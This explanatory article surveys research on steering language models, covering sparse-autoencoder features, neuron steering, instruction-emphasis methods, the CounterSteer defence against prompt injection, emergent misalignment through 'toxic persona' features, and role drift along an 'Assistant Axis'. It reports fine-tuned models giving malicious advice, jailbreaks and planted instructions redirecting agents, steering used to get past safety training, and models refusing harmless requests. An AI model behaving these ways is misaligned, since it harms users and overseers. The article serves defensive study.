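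The study covered 29 features out of millions, and all of its scores came from multiple-choice questions. The researchers estimated each answer's probability from only ten samples, so small changes like the 3% and 3.9% are doubtful. They also steered the model while it read the question, so some of the side effects may come from a distorted reading rather than from how the model answers. They concluded that feature steering "may not yet be a reliable way to achieve targeted changes". In a small side experiment, written prompts had effects and side effects comparable to those of steering.

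*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reported a similar result for Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. Turning up features linked to refusal made the model harder to jailbreak but lowered its general performance.

### Why a feature's name is a poor guide

Durmus and colleagues attribute the surprises to how researchers find features. Researchers choose a feature based on the texts that activate it, but the feature may not have a matching effect on what the model writes.

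In May 2026 Anthropic's researchers looked at this more closely in the company's online interpretability journal, the Transformer Circuits Thread. They collected ten groups of three to five features with similar-looking descriptions. In each group, only one feature changed the model's response to a given prompt when the researchers multiplied its value by a negative number. When the prompt asked what colour a sapphire is, three features seemed at first to be about blue, but one of them was not specific to blue, either in the texts that activated it or in its effect on later computation. Someone who picked a feature by its description could easily have picked one that didn't change the response.

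Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, questions the assumption behind this approach, that a vector's direction represents a concept and its length represents how much of that concept is present. He used gradient descent to find a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks, including writing with negative sentiment, at four different strengths. He also found two vectors that each steer towards their own task but steer towards an unrelated third task when added together.

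If ordinary steering vectors behaved like this, a developer who doubled the strength of a courtesy vector might get a different behaviour instead of more courtesy. Hewitt built his vectors to behave this way, so they show that it is possible but not that it is common. He accepts that some directions may be linear, but he sees no reason to regard an autoencoder's directions as more natural than his own. He advises researchers to rely on strong evaluations rather than on what a direction is supposed to mean. Anthropic's 29-feature study supports that advice, because the team found the side effects only by running every test on every feature.

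### The return to single neurons

Sparse autoencoders became popular because single neurons, the units in a transformer's MLP blocks, seemed too confusing to use. Templeton and colleagues compared 100 random neurons with 100 random features and found the features much easier to interpret. For 82% of the features in their smallest autoencoder, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation with the feature above 0.3, so most of these features did not simply duplicate single neurons.

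In November 2026, two researchers at Anthropic, one of them in the Anthropic Fellows Program, reopened the question. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, argue that earlier work paid too much attention to what makes a neuron fire and too little to what it does next. Each neuron j has one fixed output vector, u_j. When the neuron fires with strength a_j, it adds this to the residual stream:

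a_j u_j

A neuron in effect performs activation steering, except that the model itself sets the steering vector's strength based on the context.

One neuron in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fires on a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on a question about the fourth Gospel, the Gospel of John. The two subjects are otherwise unrelated, but the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John" in both cases. An automatic description based on the neuron's inputs had not mentioned the name. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled, and that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

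Their companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tests whether this is useful for steering. For each behaviour, a Claude agent or a simple similarity search picked neurons in open-weight models, using the passages that activated them most, automatic descriptions, and a readout of what each output vector contributes. The researchers then used those output vectors to steer the models. They worked about as well as vectors from trained methods, although finding the neurons required no training or labelled examples. The neurons were less effective at detecting harmful text, where they usually beat keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

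Other teams have reached compatible results. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that explaining a model's computation takes no more neurons than autoencoder features. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), at the interpretability company Goodfire, studied Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Given a short description of a neuron, a second model could tell passages that activated it from random text with 95% accuracy. Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

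These results contradict the 2024 comparison less directly than they might seem to. Templeton and colleagues judged neurons by the texts that activated them, the test that the "John" neuron fails. They also studied Claude 3 Sonnet, while the newer results come from open-weight models.

For developers using an open-weight model, the main advantage of steering with neurons is lower cost. Most cannot afford to train an autoencoder with millions of features, but the model already has neurons. An agent could search them for one that makes replies more courteous, and the developer could add its output vector to the residual stream the same day. The developer would still need to test for side effects.

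## 2023 to 2026: steering models towards written instructions

Clamping a feature pushes a model towards a concept, but a directive is usually a sentence, often with a condition in it. Since 2023 researchers have developed two ways to steer with the sentence itself. Attention steering leaves the sentence in the context window and gives it more influence. The other approach measures how the sentence changes the model's activations and stores that change as a steering vector, which can work alongside the sentence or replace it. Both need access to the model's internals, so the experiments described here all used open-weight models.

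### Giving an instruction more attention

To emphasise an instruction, the software multiplies the attention weights of its tokens by some number M and rescales all the weights so that they add up to 1 again. If the instruction's share of the attention was π, it becomes

π′ = Mπ / (Mπ + 1 − π)

Suppose the instruction receives 10% of the attention and M is 5. Its 0.10 becomes 0.50, the rest of the text keeps 0.90, and the total is 1.40. Dividing by 1.40 gives the instruction 36%. Everything else, including the user's question, falls from 90% to 64%.

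Split-softmax, which the Harvard team tested as a remedy for drift, belongs to this family. The other methods differ mainly in how they set M and which attention heads they change.

*Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) introduces PASTA, a method meant to give language models an equivalent of bold type. The user marks part of the prompt, and the software multiplies the weight of every other token by 0.01 in certain attention heads. After rescaling, this is the same as an M of 100, so an instruction that had 10% of a head's attention ends up with 92%.

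Steering every head this strongly does harm. LLaMA-7B wrote JSON less well that way than it did without steering. The team therefore steered each head on its own, using 1,000 examples from each of four tasks, and kept only the heads that ranked high on all four. Steering 50 to 100 heads worked best. A developer has to run this search only once per model, but it takes a great many test runs.

In one task the model read a short biography and had to give the person's occupation as JSON. With the instruction alone, LLaMA-7B produced valid JSON 60% of the time. PASTA raised this to 97%, or to 88% when the search for attention heads used only the other three tasks. Without PASTA, putting asterisks around the instruction lowered the rate to 19%. PASTA's gains here are unusually large partly because LLaMA-7B had not been trained to follow instructions.

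On the same task, PASTA raised the share of valid JSON responses in GPT-J, another early open model, from 29% to 92%, but the share of responses with the right occupation fell from 25% to 19%. The extra emphasis on the format seems to have reduced the biography's influence on the responses.

Venkateswaran and Contractor (2025), in *Spotlight Your Instructions*, avoided the search for which heads to steer by steering every head more gently. Their method, SpotLight, sets a target share of attention for the instruction, 10% in the main experiments. If the current share is below the target, SpotLight multiplies the instruction's attention weights by M, the target divided by the current share, and then rescales all the weights to sum to 100%. An instruction with 2% of the attention gets an M of 5 and ends up with 9.3%, while one that already has 12% gets no boost.

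SpotLight was tested on seven models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, using IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts whose instructions a program can check, such as "write in more than 400 words". SpotLight raised the share of prompts on which a model followed every instruction by 5 to 11 percentage points. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share rose from 42% to 51%.

Venkateswaran and Contractor also built five-turn conversations to test whether SpotLight reduces instruction drift. Accuracy fell by an average of 18.2% over the five turns without SpotLight and by 9.3% with it. Repeating the instructions at every turn reduced the unsteered models' drop from about 20% to about 5%. Repetition therefore seems to limit the drop at least as well as SpotLight, though it takes up space in the context window. Using both gave a further improvement. Five turns is also a short conversation compared with those of an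 agent that works for hours.

*Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues, 2025) describes an even simpler method, InstABoost, which applies the same M in every head and layer, whatever share of attention the instruction already has. Attention converts token scores into weights the same way a model converts word scores into probabilities, so adding a constant B to the instruction's scores makes M equal to e^B. An M of 5 corresponds to a B of about 1.6.

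They justify this with a simplified model in which instructions and the rest of the text supply competing rules. If m instruction rules and k competing rules apply at some step, a competing rule must become stronger by a factor of roughly

(mM + k) / (m + k)

to override the instruction. With one instruction, nine competing rules and an M of 5, the factor is 14 / 10 = 1.4. But some "competing" rules are simply the details of what the user wants, and a large M weakens them too.

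The researchers tested InstABoost on Llama 3 8B Instruct, tuning M separately for each of 15 tasks. On tasks that asked for an emotional tone, the written instruction alone succeeded 69% of the time, compared with 88% for InstABoost. InstABoost made no difference to question answering and lowered the score for avoiding toxic text from 64% to 62%.

Guardieiro and colleagues' averages don't quite support their claim that InstABoost matches or outperforms every alternative. SpotLight reached 93% on emotion. On jailbreak tasks, where success meant getting past the model's safety training, adding a random vector to the activations succeeded 83% of the time and InstABoost 59%. The written instruction alone never worked. A developer who lets customers choose which text to boost might therefore be giving them a way around the model's safeguards.

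### Checking each step for oversteering

A model that puts too much attention on the instruction can neglect the request. Guardieiro and colleagues asked Llama 3 to define art while sounding sad. With SpotLight's target set to 40%, the model described its sadness and ignored the question. Venkateswaran and Contractor instructed seven models in the system prompt to refuse harmful requests. With PASTA, two of them refused all the harmless requests as well.

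Kang and Kim (2026), in *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*, measured this trade-off with school maths problems that also specified an output format. Without steering, the model got the format right 79.2% of the time and the answer right 82.7% of the time. Steering with SpotLight raised format accuracy to 98.8% but cut answer accuracy to 38.0%. A different configuration of SpotLight did much less harm, with 95.4% of formats and 78.7% of answers correct, so a developer who copies settings from a paper could get either result.

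Their own method, DIRECTER, changes the strength at every token. It works on keys, the stored vectors that attention compares with each new token to compute its scores. Scaling up the keys of the instruction's tokens gives the instruction more influence. The procedure is as follows:

1. After reading the prompt, steer one layer at a time and rank the layers by how much each disturbs the model's activations.
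2. For each new token, run the model without steering and record the probabilities.
3. Run it again with all the layers steered, and see which token now comes first.
4. Accept the steered result if the unsteered model also found that token plausible.
5. Otherwise drop the less sensitive half of the layers and try again. If no layers are left, use the unsteered result.

The test in step 4 is

p(steered favourite) ≥ β × p(unsteered favourite)

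where both probabilities come from the unsteered model and β is a threshold between 0 and 1. Suppose β is 0.5, and the unsteered model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.5, "Here" 0.3 and an opening JSON bracket 0.1. The threshold is 0.25. If steering makes "Here" the favourite, DIRECTER accepts it. If steering makes the bracket the favourite, DIRECTER rejects the result and steers fewer layers. And if even the second most likely token is below the threshold, it skips steering for that token, which saves time.

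On the maths problems, DIRECTER got 99.1% of the formats and 86.9% of the answers right, but putting a few sample answers in the prompt worked just as well. DIRECTER averaged 76.5% across all of Kang and Kim's tests, which included IFEval and a set of long documents, compared with 70.0% for no steering and 72.1% for the better configuration of SpotLight. It slowed generation by about 16%.

The plausibility test also limits how much DIRECTER can help a model follow an instruction. DIRECTER can tip a close decision towards the instruction, because the model already gave the right token a fairly high probability. But when an instruction has lost nearly all its influence, the right token may have a very low probability, and the test would then reject the correction.

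Attention steering can also use more memory and time. *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* points out that earlier methods must store the full table of attention weights. This makes them incompatible with FlashAttention, a popular way of computing attention that saves memory by never storing that table. The paper proposes SEKA, which edits the keys before the model computes attention. In Venkateswaran and Contractor's tests, SpotLight increased Llama 3.1 8B's average time per IFEval response from 3.7 to 4.9 seconds.

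### Turning an instruction into a vector

Attention steering needs the instruction's text. In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering* (2024), Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues at ETH Zürich and Microsoft Research tested whether a vector could replace it. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in the instruction, such as "List some facts about Lionel Messi" with and without a request for valid JSON. They recorded the residual stream at the last token of each prompt, averaged the difference between the two prompts over many pairs, and scaled the result to length 1 to get a direction u for each instruction.

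Instead of adding a fixed amount, Stolfo and colleagues chose the strength c so that the activations reached their usual level for prompts that contain the instruction:

c = z̄ − x·u

x′ = x + cu

Here x·u measures how far the current vector x lies along u, and z̄ is the average of that measurement over the prompts with the instruction. In the toy model with two activations, let u be (1, 0) and z̄ be 3. If x is (1, 1), then c is 2 and the steered vector is (3, 1). If x is already (3, 1), then c is 0 and steering leaves it unchanged.

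The researchers steered a single layer at every token. To choose the layer, they tried several on separate test requests and checked that the text stayed fluent. If no layer improved on the unsteered model, they did not steer for that instruction.

The main test used format instructions from IFEval, including casing, bullet points and the language of the reply. Heyman and Vandeputte later reran the team's code for their own study, *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), and reported results for each of the four models. The table gives the percentage of responses that followed the instruction.

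| | Phi-3 Mini | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 11.9 | 10.6 | 6.8 | 11.4 |
| Vector only | 29.0 | 39.1 | 19.8 | 30.8 |
| Written instruction only | 72.5 | 66.8 | 61.8 | 85.7 |
| Both | 81.7 | 79.0 | 62.5 | 88.7 |

The first row is above zero because models sometimes comply by accident, for instance by writing a sentence without commas. The vector carries information about the instruction, but the written instruction works far better. Adding the vector to the written instruction helped the two smallest models a lot and the other two only a little. The original figures for the vector alone were lower for three of the models, and only 14.1% for Mistral 7B.

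Results varied widely between instructions. On Phi-3, the vector worked well for lowercase text and highlighting. It did badly on instructions to end the response with a particular sentence, because that sentence changed from prompt to prompt and the vector was an average over all of them.

The researchers also checked which tokens each vector made more likely. These included opening brackets and the word "json" for the JSON vector, and "Islam" and "Pakistan" for the Urdu vector, which therefore encoded associations with the language as well as the request to write in it.

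A separate vector for each length limit would have been impractical, so the team made one general vector for brevity and set its strength by hand. When they asked Phi-3 for a film plot, the response shrank from 15 sentences at strength 0 to 3 at strength 20 and 1 at strength 40. When they gave the model written limits of one to five sentences, adding the vector at strength 20 made it keep to each limit more often. The vector only makes responses shorter, so the written instruction still has to specify the maximum number of sentences.

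In experiments on single words, Stolfo and colleagues first made vectors from instructions not to use a certain word. Adding these vectors made the word more likely to appear, because they represented the word but not the negation. The team then made a vector for including the word and subtracted it. In one example, Phi-3 used "steps" despite an instruction to avoid "step", but wrote "comprehensive guide" after the team subtracted the vector. Twenty examples were enough to make a vector for a new word, and the method made Phi-3 and Gemma 2 2B better at both including and excluding words.

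Steering towards two instructions at once also worked. The team inserted each vector at its own best layer because earlier researchers had little success merging vectors into one. Phi-3 got better at following both format and length instructions, and at both writing in lowercase and avoiding a given word. None of these pairs conflicted, and the team expected conflicting instructions to be harder.

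Vectors taken from one model could also work in a related model. When the researchers took vectors from the instruction-trained versions of Gemma 2 and added them to the base versions, which had not yet had instruction training, the base models followed format instructions better. For the 2B model, these vectors worked better than vectors made from the base model itself.

For each request, GPT-4o wrote five yes-or-no questions about what a good answer should contain, then used them to grade the quality of the responses. Steering usually lowered the scores slightly, by about as much as adding the written instruction did. In a few cases the model repeated itself or produced nonsense.

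A steering vector may cause such damage by changing the model's attention. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik argue in *Don't Lose Focus* that vectors can shift attention away from the tokens a model needs to reason and find facts in its context. Their method, SKOP, restricts steering so that attention to a small set of important tokens stays the same. If they are right, an ordinary steering vector for courtesy might weaken the influence of a written rule about deletions.

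### Better vectors

A steering vector that recovers less than two-thirds of a written instruction's effect is a poor substitute for the instruction. Two 2026 studies suggest that part of the shortfall comes from how researchers make and apply vectors.

Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, examined which activations to build a steering vector from. To make a model fill its replies with emoji, for example, a researcher could record activations while the model reads a reply full of emoji, or at the end of a prompt that asks for one. The team compared such sources on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 20 target behaviours ranging from mentioning dogs to refusing requests.

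Steering with activations from the last token of the prompt, just before the reply begins, succeeded 48% of the time on average, compared with 20% for activations averaged over a finished reply. Stolfo and colleagues had taken their activations from the last prompt token.

Ye and colleagues explain this by distinguishing what a model is about to do from what it has already written. They tested the idea with tasks such as giving the opposite of a word. Given the prompt "big", the model has to find the opposite before it answers "small", and that work is over once it has answered, even though the answer is now visible. Vectors taken from before the answer made models give opposites far more reliably than vectors taken from after it.

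Activations from just before an answer also contain a lot that is unrelated to the target behaviour, such as the topic of the question. The team removed this with tail subtraction. They first recorded the model's activations after an instruction to talk about dogs, a few examples, a question, and an unfinished reply such as "During the week, I feel less stressed with my". They then recorded its activations after the same question and unfinished reply without the instruction or examples, and subtracted the second recording from the first.

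Averaging these differences into a vector gave a success rate of 86% on Gemma 2 9B, compared with 60% for an ordinary contrast between positive and negative examples. The rates were 55% and 35% on Llama 3.1 8B, and 73% and 58% on Qwen2.5 7B. Each score is the best from a search over layers and strengths, so a developer who must choose one setting should expect lower rates.

Heyman and Vandeputte looked at how a vector should be applied, by comparing it with what a prompt does inside the model. They ran the same responses with and without the instruction in the prompt and subtracted the activations. The instruction had a strong effect at some tokens and almost none at others, unlike a vector that pushes equally hard everywhere. So they trained a small function to set the strength from the model's own activations:

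h′ = h + α · max(0, w·h + b) · v

Training determines v, w and b for each instruction, and the developer chooses α. The push is zero at any token where w·h + b is negative.

With no instruction in the prompt, their best version, which steers every layer, followed the format instructions 69.0% of the time on Phi-3, 68.7% on Gemma 2 2B, 61.1% on Mistral 7B and 71.9% on Gemma 2 9B. On the first three models, this is close to the rate with a written instruction. On Gemma 2 9B, it is well below the 85.7% reached with a written instruction, and the coherence score fell from 94.8 to 82.3. The method needs a separate training run for each instruction, on responses that already follow it.

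These tests used short exchanges, and Ye and colleagues did not test steering over several turns. In a long conversation, the effects of earlier steering stay in the model's cache of stored vectors, so a strength that suits the first reply could be too high by the tenth turn. The DIAL experiments are somewhat reassuring because steering at every token best preserved a behaviour from one turn to the next.

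### Weakening instructions that the model should ignore

Activation steering can also protect a developer's directive against prompt injection. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) uses it to make a model less likely to obey commands planted in the text it retrieves. The method weakens the effect of those commands without changing the directive.

Russinovich, who works at Microsoft, compared cases in which a model followed a planted instruction with cases in which it resisted. He took the average difference as a direction, d, and accepted it only if subtracting it made the model follow fewer planted instructions and adding it made the model follow more. On Llama 3.1 8B, adding it raised the share of successful attacks from 13.5% to 55.8%. Most candidate directions failed this causal test, including some that separated attacks from harmless text very well but had no effect on what the model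 did.

While the model reads a tool result, such as an email, CounterSteer changes the activations h of every token in it, at a few layers:

h′ = ‖h‖ × (h − ασd) / ‖h − ασd‖

Here σ is the normal spread of the activations along d, and α is the strength. The rest of the formula restores the vector's original length. For example, if h is (3, 4), d is (1, 0) and ασ is 3, the subtraction gives (0, 4), and rescaling to h's length of 5 gives (0, 5). The software only has to track which tokens came from a tool, so it doesn't need an attack detector that an attacker could fool.

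Russinovich tested five models on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out office tasks while reading text that contains planted instructions.

| Model | Successful attacks, no defence | Successful attacks, CounterSteer | Harmless tasks completed, relative to no defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 47.5% | 7.9% | 94.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 48.9% | 7.2% | 94.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 23.9% | 0.6% | 92.9% |
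| GLM-4.5-Air | 22.2% | 5.6% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.0% | 5.0% | 100% |

The last row means little, because Llama 3.1 8B completed only about a quarter of the harmless tasks to begin with. Performance fell more on a harder benchmark, where GLM-4.5-Air kept 78.8% of its normal performance. Some filters blocked more attacks on AgentDojo, but with them the models completed far fewer harmless tasks. One filter cut successful attacks on gpt-oss-20b to 1.1% and completed harmless tasks to 58.2% of normal.

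In a stronger test, a program repeatedly rewrote its planted instructions in response to the defended agent. It succeeded 17.5% of the time against the defended gpt-oss-20b, compared with 67.3% against the undefended model.

CounterSteer is much weaker against attacks that change a detail of something the user wants, such as the account number on a payment. Russinovich tried 24 wordings of the attack in each of 18 such cases, and at least one succeeded in 13 of them. When the attacker wanted a different action, at least one succeeded in 3 of 18 cases.

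The difference seems to depend on when the model decides. When the attack substituted a detail, his probes could detect the model's choice only once it was writing that detail into its tool call. Steering while the model read the email was too early, and steering while it wrote did not remove the problem either. With SecAlign, a defence that fine-tunes the model, the same attack succeeded in 1 of 18 cases. For payments, code that checks the account number against an approved list would be more dependable than steering or SecAlign.

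The method also doesn't stop attacks that exploit authority the user has handed over. If a user says "do whatever Ana's email asks" and someone has tampered with the email, following it is arguably what the user requested. Every attack that still succeeded against gpt-oss-20b in the main test was of this kind.

### Which directives a vector can carry through compaction

If compaction removes a written rule from the conversation, a steering vector can still be applied, but attention steering has no text left to emphasise. None of these researchers compacted a conversation, but their tests without a written instruction are similar. In those tests, compliance was between 20% and 39% with Stolfo and colleagues' vectors, and between 61% and 72% with Heyman and Vandeputte's trained vectors.

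Those figures are for formatting rules, which apply to the whole response and need no information from the conversation. Heyman and Vandeputte found that for several types of instruction, a single direction barely reproduced the prompt's effect. Five of the types also had arguments, such as the number of sections, and one vector cannot distinguish "two sections" from "three".

Conditional rules are even harder, as the failed "goose" vector suggested. A vector made from "Delete nothing without approval" might even make the assistant more likely to delete things, just as the first vectors for banned words made those words more likely to appear.

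Steering also gets harder as the number of rules grows. A system prompt with 20 directives would need 20 vectors, each with its own layer and strength, but Stolfo and colleagues combined only two at a time. Changing any rule would mean collecting examples and testing for side effects again.

For the email assistant, a steering vector is a reasonable backup for instructions to be courteous or to reply in French. The deletion rule should go back into the context window word for word after every compaction, so that attention steering can emphasise it.

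## 2025 and 2026: keeping a model in its assistant role

Chatbots normally answer as a helpful, polite assistant that says it is an AI. Companies train this character into a model that has already learned from text containing many other characters, and the model sometimes drops the assistant role. Anthropic had steered Golden Gate Claude with a single concept. In 2025 and 2026, OpenAI and researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme looked for directions that control the character as a whole, and tested whether steering along them keeps a model in its role.

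### Bad car advice and the "toxic persona"

OpenAI's work started from a discovery by Betley and colleagues. When they fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security holes, it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. This effect is called emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, showed that training data other than code can also cause emergent misalignment. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o on correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong answers. Training on wrong answers in any of these fields made the model broadly misaligned, while training on correct answers did not. When a user needed money quickly, a version trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

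The team got the same effect by rewarding o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers. Because a reward is a number and carries little information about how to be malicious, they suspected that training was drawing on something the model already represented. Some of the models trained this way mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

To find out what had changed, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, trained on the middle layer of GPT-4o. They called the procedure model diffing:

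1. Run the original and fine-tuned models on the same 44 test questions, and record the average activation of every feature.
2. Rank the features by how much their activation rose.
3. Add the direction of each of the top 1,000 features to the original model's activations, and keep the ten that cause the most misalignment while leaving at least 90% of answers coherent.
4. Subtract those ten directions in the misaligned models to see whether the behaviour improves, and read the texts that activate each feature.

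Feature #10, which the team named the "toxic persona", had the strongest effect of the ten. It activated on speech by morally dubious characters and on jailbreaks that tell a model to play a role. Adding its direction made ordinary GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other features were about sarcasm. In Anthropic's 29-feature study, some features did not have the effects their names suggested. OpenAI's team avoided much of that problem by choosing features for their effects and naming them afterwards.

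Wang and colleagues' explanation is that a model learns many characters from its original training text. Strengthening a character who gives terrible advice can make the wrong answers in the training data more probable, but it also strengthens the character's other behaviour.

The toxic persona feature also gave early warning of misalignment. Its activation rose substantially when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the model still scored zero for misalignment. Visible misalignment appeared at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. The team repaired a misaligned model by training it further. After 35 training steps on secure code, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training on correct health advice reduced the figure to 0.5%, though some other kinds of bad behaviour had not fully returned to normal after 180 steps.

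The same mechanism seems to exist outside OpenAI's models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in well-behaved models and returned the rates of misaligned models close to their original levels.

### The features that bad advice suppressed

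The 2025 paper focused on features that became more active. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, published that December, looked at the 1,000 features whose activation fell most. The researchers steered misaligned models towards each of these features in turn. At every token, they added a vector 0.4 times as long as a typical residual-stream vector.

The feature that had fallen furthest, #-1, worked best. Turning it up reduced misalignment to below 1% in all the misaligned models, and fewer than 1% of answers were incoherent. Every other feature that restored good behaviour made the answers less coherent.

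Feature #-1 responds to explanatory, consumer-advice prose on the web. In chats, it is most active at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Turning it up made answers clear, neutral and practical, while turning it down made them "creative, abstract, and whimsical". OpenAI therefore calls it the "assistant persona" feature.

Turning up the toxic persona feature made the original model malicious, and turning it down made the misaligned models less so. Turning down the helpful features had only a limited effect on the original model. OpenAI concludes that the toxic features drive misalignment and the assistant features protect against it. If so, a developer could either suppress the toxic features or strengthen the assistant ones. However, both experiments concerned models deliberately trained on bad data, and neither tested whether steering keeps an ordinary model in its assistant role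 during a long conversation.

### Persona vectors

*Persona Vectors* (2025), by Chen, Arditi and colleagues, automated the 2023 method of subtracting one set of activations from another, without using an autoencoder. A user supplies only a trait's name and description. Lambert describes the process in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models. A language model writes pairs of system prompts, one to bring out the trait and one to suppress it. The target model answers questions under both, and the software averages its activations over each whole response. The subtraction and the choice of layer work as they did in 2023.

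*The Assistant Axis* (2026), by Lu and colleagues, reused this recipe for 240 traits, with five pairs of prompts and 40 questions for each. In their sample pair for "impolite", one prompt tells the model to be harsh and the other tells it to stay polite. The developer of the email assistant could subtract the resulting vector to encourage courtesy without writing any examples. The recipe may not give the strongest vector, though, because Ye and colleagues found that activations averaged over a finished reply steer much less well than activations from just before the reply.

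A developer can subtract the persona vector for an unwanted trait while the model generates text. Alternatively, in preventative steering, the developer adds the vector during fine-tuning and stops adding it afterwards. According to Lambert's book, adding the vector means the model doesn't have to move in that direction to fit the data.

Suppose some training data would push a model's activations along the hallucination direction from 1 to 3. Ordinary fine-tuning would change the weights until they produced the extra 2. If software adds the 2 during training, the weights don't need to change to produce it, and the activations return to 1 when the software stops. Real training is messier because the weights also change for other reasons.

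Chen and Arditi compared the two methods in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* (2025), as part of the Anthropic Fellows Program. They taught Qwen2.5 7B, a small open-weight model, 1,000 facts from after its original training data ended. The model answered 6% of questions about the new facts correctly before this training and 93% afterwards. Training a model to state unfamiliar facts can also make it more likely to invent things.

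Both kinds of steering could bring hallucination back to its original level. But steering during use cut accuracy on the new facts to 37%, while steering during training left it at 79%. Steering during use also substantially lowered the model's MMLU score, which steering during training preserved.

The side effects of steering may also depend on where the vector is added. In *Steering at the Source* (2026), steering only selected attention heads preserved MMLU scores better than the alternatives for removing a trait, but not for adding one.

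A model can keep its MMLU score while its safety training weakens. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) therefore tested how often three models went along with harmful requests after being fine-tuned on data that encouraged hallucination or sycophancy. This table gives the results for hallucination at the strongest setting.

| Model | Harmful requests answered, no steering | Harmful requests answered, preventative steering | Hallucination score after steering |
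|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |

Steering changed the models' response to harmful requests far more than it changed hallucination, the trait it was meant to control. The models handled harmful requests better, but training on the hallucination data seems to have weakened their refusals, so steering may have been undoing some of that damage. With sycophancy, the effects were smaller, but some were harmful. Llama's rate of harmful answers rose from 8.2% to 11.9% on one safety test, and the larger Qwen model's rate rose from 42% to 59% on another.

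Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once. They also steered a single layer, while Chen and Arditi steered every layer, which may partly explain why the vector suppressed so little hallucination. Still, a developer who checked only MMLU would have noticed none of these changes.

### Mapping 275 characters

Persona vectors handle one trait at a time. Lu and colleagues, who worked in the Anthropic Fellows programme and MATS, a research training scheme, looked for the most important difference between a model's possible characters. They studied three open-weight models: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

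The researchers had each model answer questions in 275 roles, including editor and ghost, and used a second model to check whether each response fit the role. They averaged the activations for each role into a vector, then used principal component analysis to find the direction along which these vectors varied most.

In all three models, that direction ran from characters resembling the usual assistant to characters very unlike it. In Gemma, engineers and reviewers were near one end, and bohemians, hermits and bards near the other. The ordinary assistant was at the same end as the engineers. To get a direction that does not depend on how this analysis turns out in a particular model, Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as

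v = (average activations as the assistant) − (average over the other roles)

They then steered the models along it. When they told Qwen that it was a debugger and asked its name, it normally replied that it was Qwen, a language model. When they steered it away from the assistant end, it said it was Alex Carter, a software developer with over ten years' experience. When they pushed it further, it called itself C-17 and claimed to "pray to the god of the code". Llama's and Gemma's replies also became mystical and poetic at the extreme.

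The axis seems to exist before a model is trained as an assistant. The team took the axis from chat-trained models and used it to steer base versions of Gemma and Llama, which had no assistant training. Steering towards the assistant end made the base models describe themselves more often as therapists or consultants, and less often as having a religious purpose. Later training apparently builds the assistant partly from helpful human characters that the model has already learned.

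### Which conversations cause drift

To see when models leave the assistant role by themselves, Lu and colleagues had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. There were 100 conversations on each of four subjects for every pairing of a tested model with one of three simulated users. They measured the model's position as the projection of its activations onto the axis:

p = h·v

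where h is the residual-stream vector and v has length 1. A high p means that the model is close to its usual assistant character.

All three models stayed in the assistant's range during coding conversations and mostly did during writing tasks, although Gemma drifted in some. Therapy-like conversations and philosophical conversations about AI moved all three well outside that range. The models drifted most when users disclosed emotional distress, pressed them to reflect on their own nature or asked for a particular literary voice. Requests for a checklist or a technical explanation kept them in the assistant role.

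This differs from instruction drift, which the Harvard researchers linked to falling attention to the system prompt. Here, the content of the user's latest message predicted much of the model's next position on the axis (R² between 0.53 and 0.77), but very little of the change from its previous position (R² of 0.10). A single message can therefore cause a lot of drift, even though a long conversation about spreadsheets may cause none. The drift can also reverse. In one conversation, a jailbreak got Qwen to play a broker of inside information, but Qwen returned to the assistant's range after several ordinary how-to questions. It then refused to help with a fake passport in half of the runs.

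Leaving the assistant role made harmful behaviour more likely but not inevitable. The team put Qwen into each of the 275 roles, then asked it harmful questions. The further its first answer was from the assistant end, the more often it gave harmful answers later, with a moderate correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. The "angel" and "demon" roles were about equally far from the assistant, but Qwen was more harmful as a demon.

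### Activation capping

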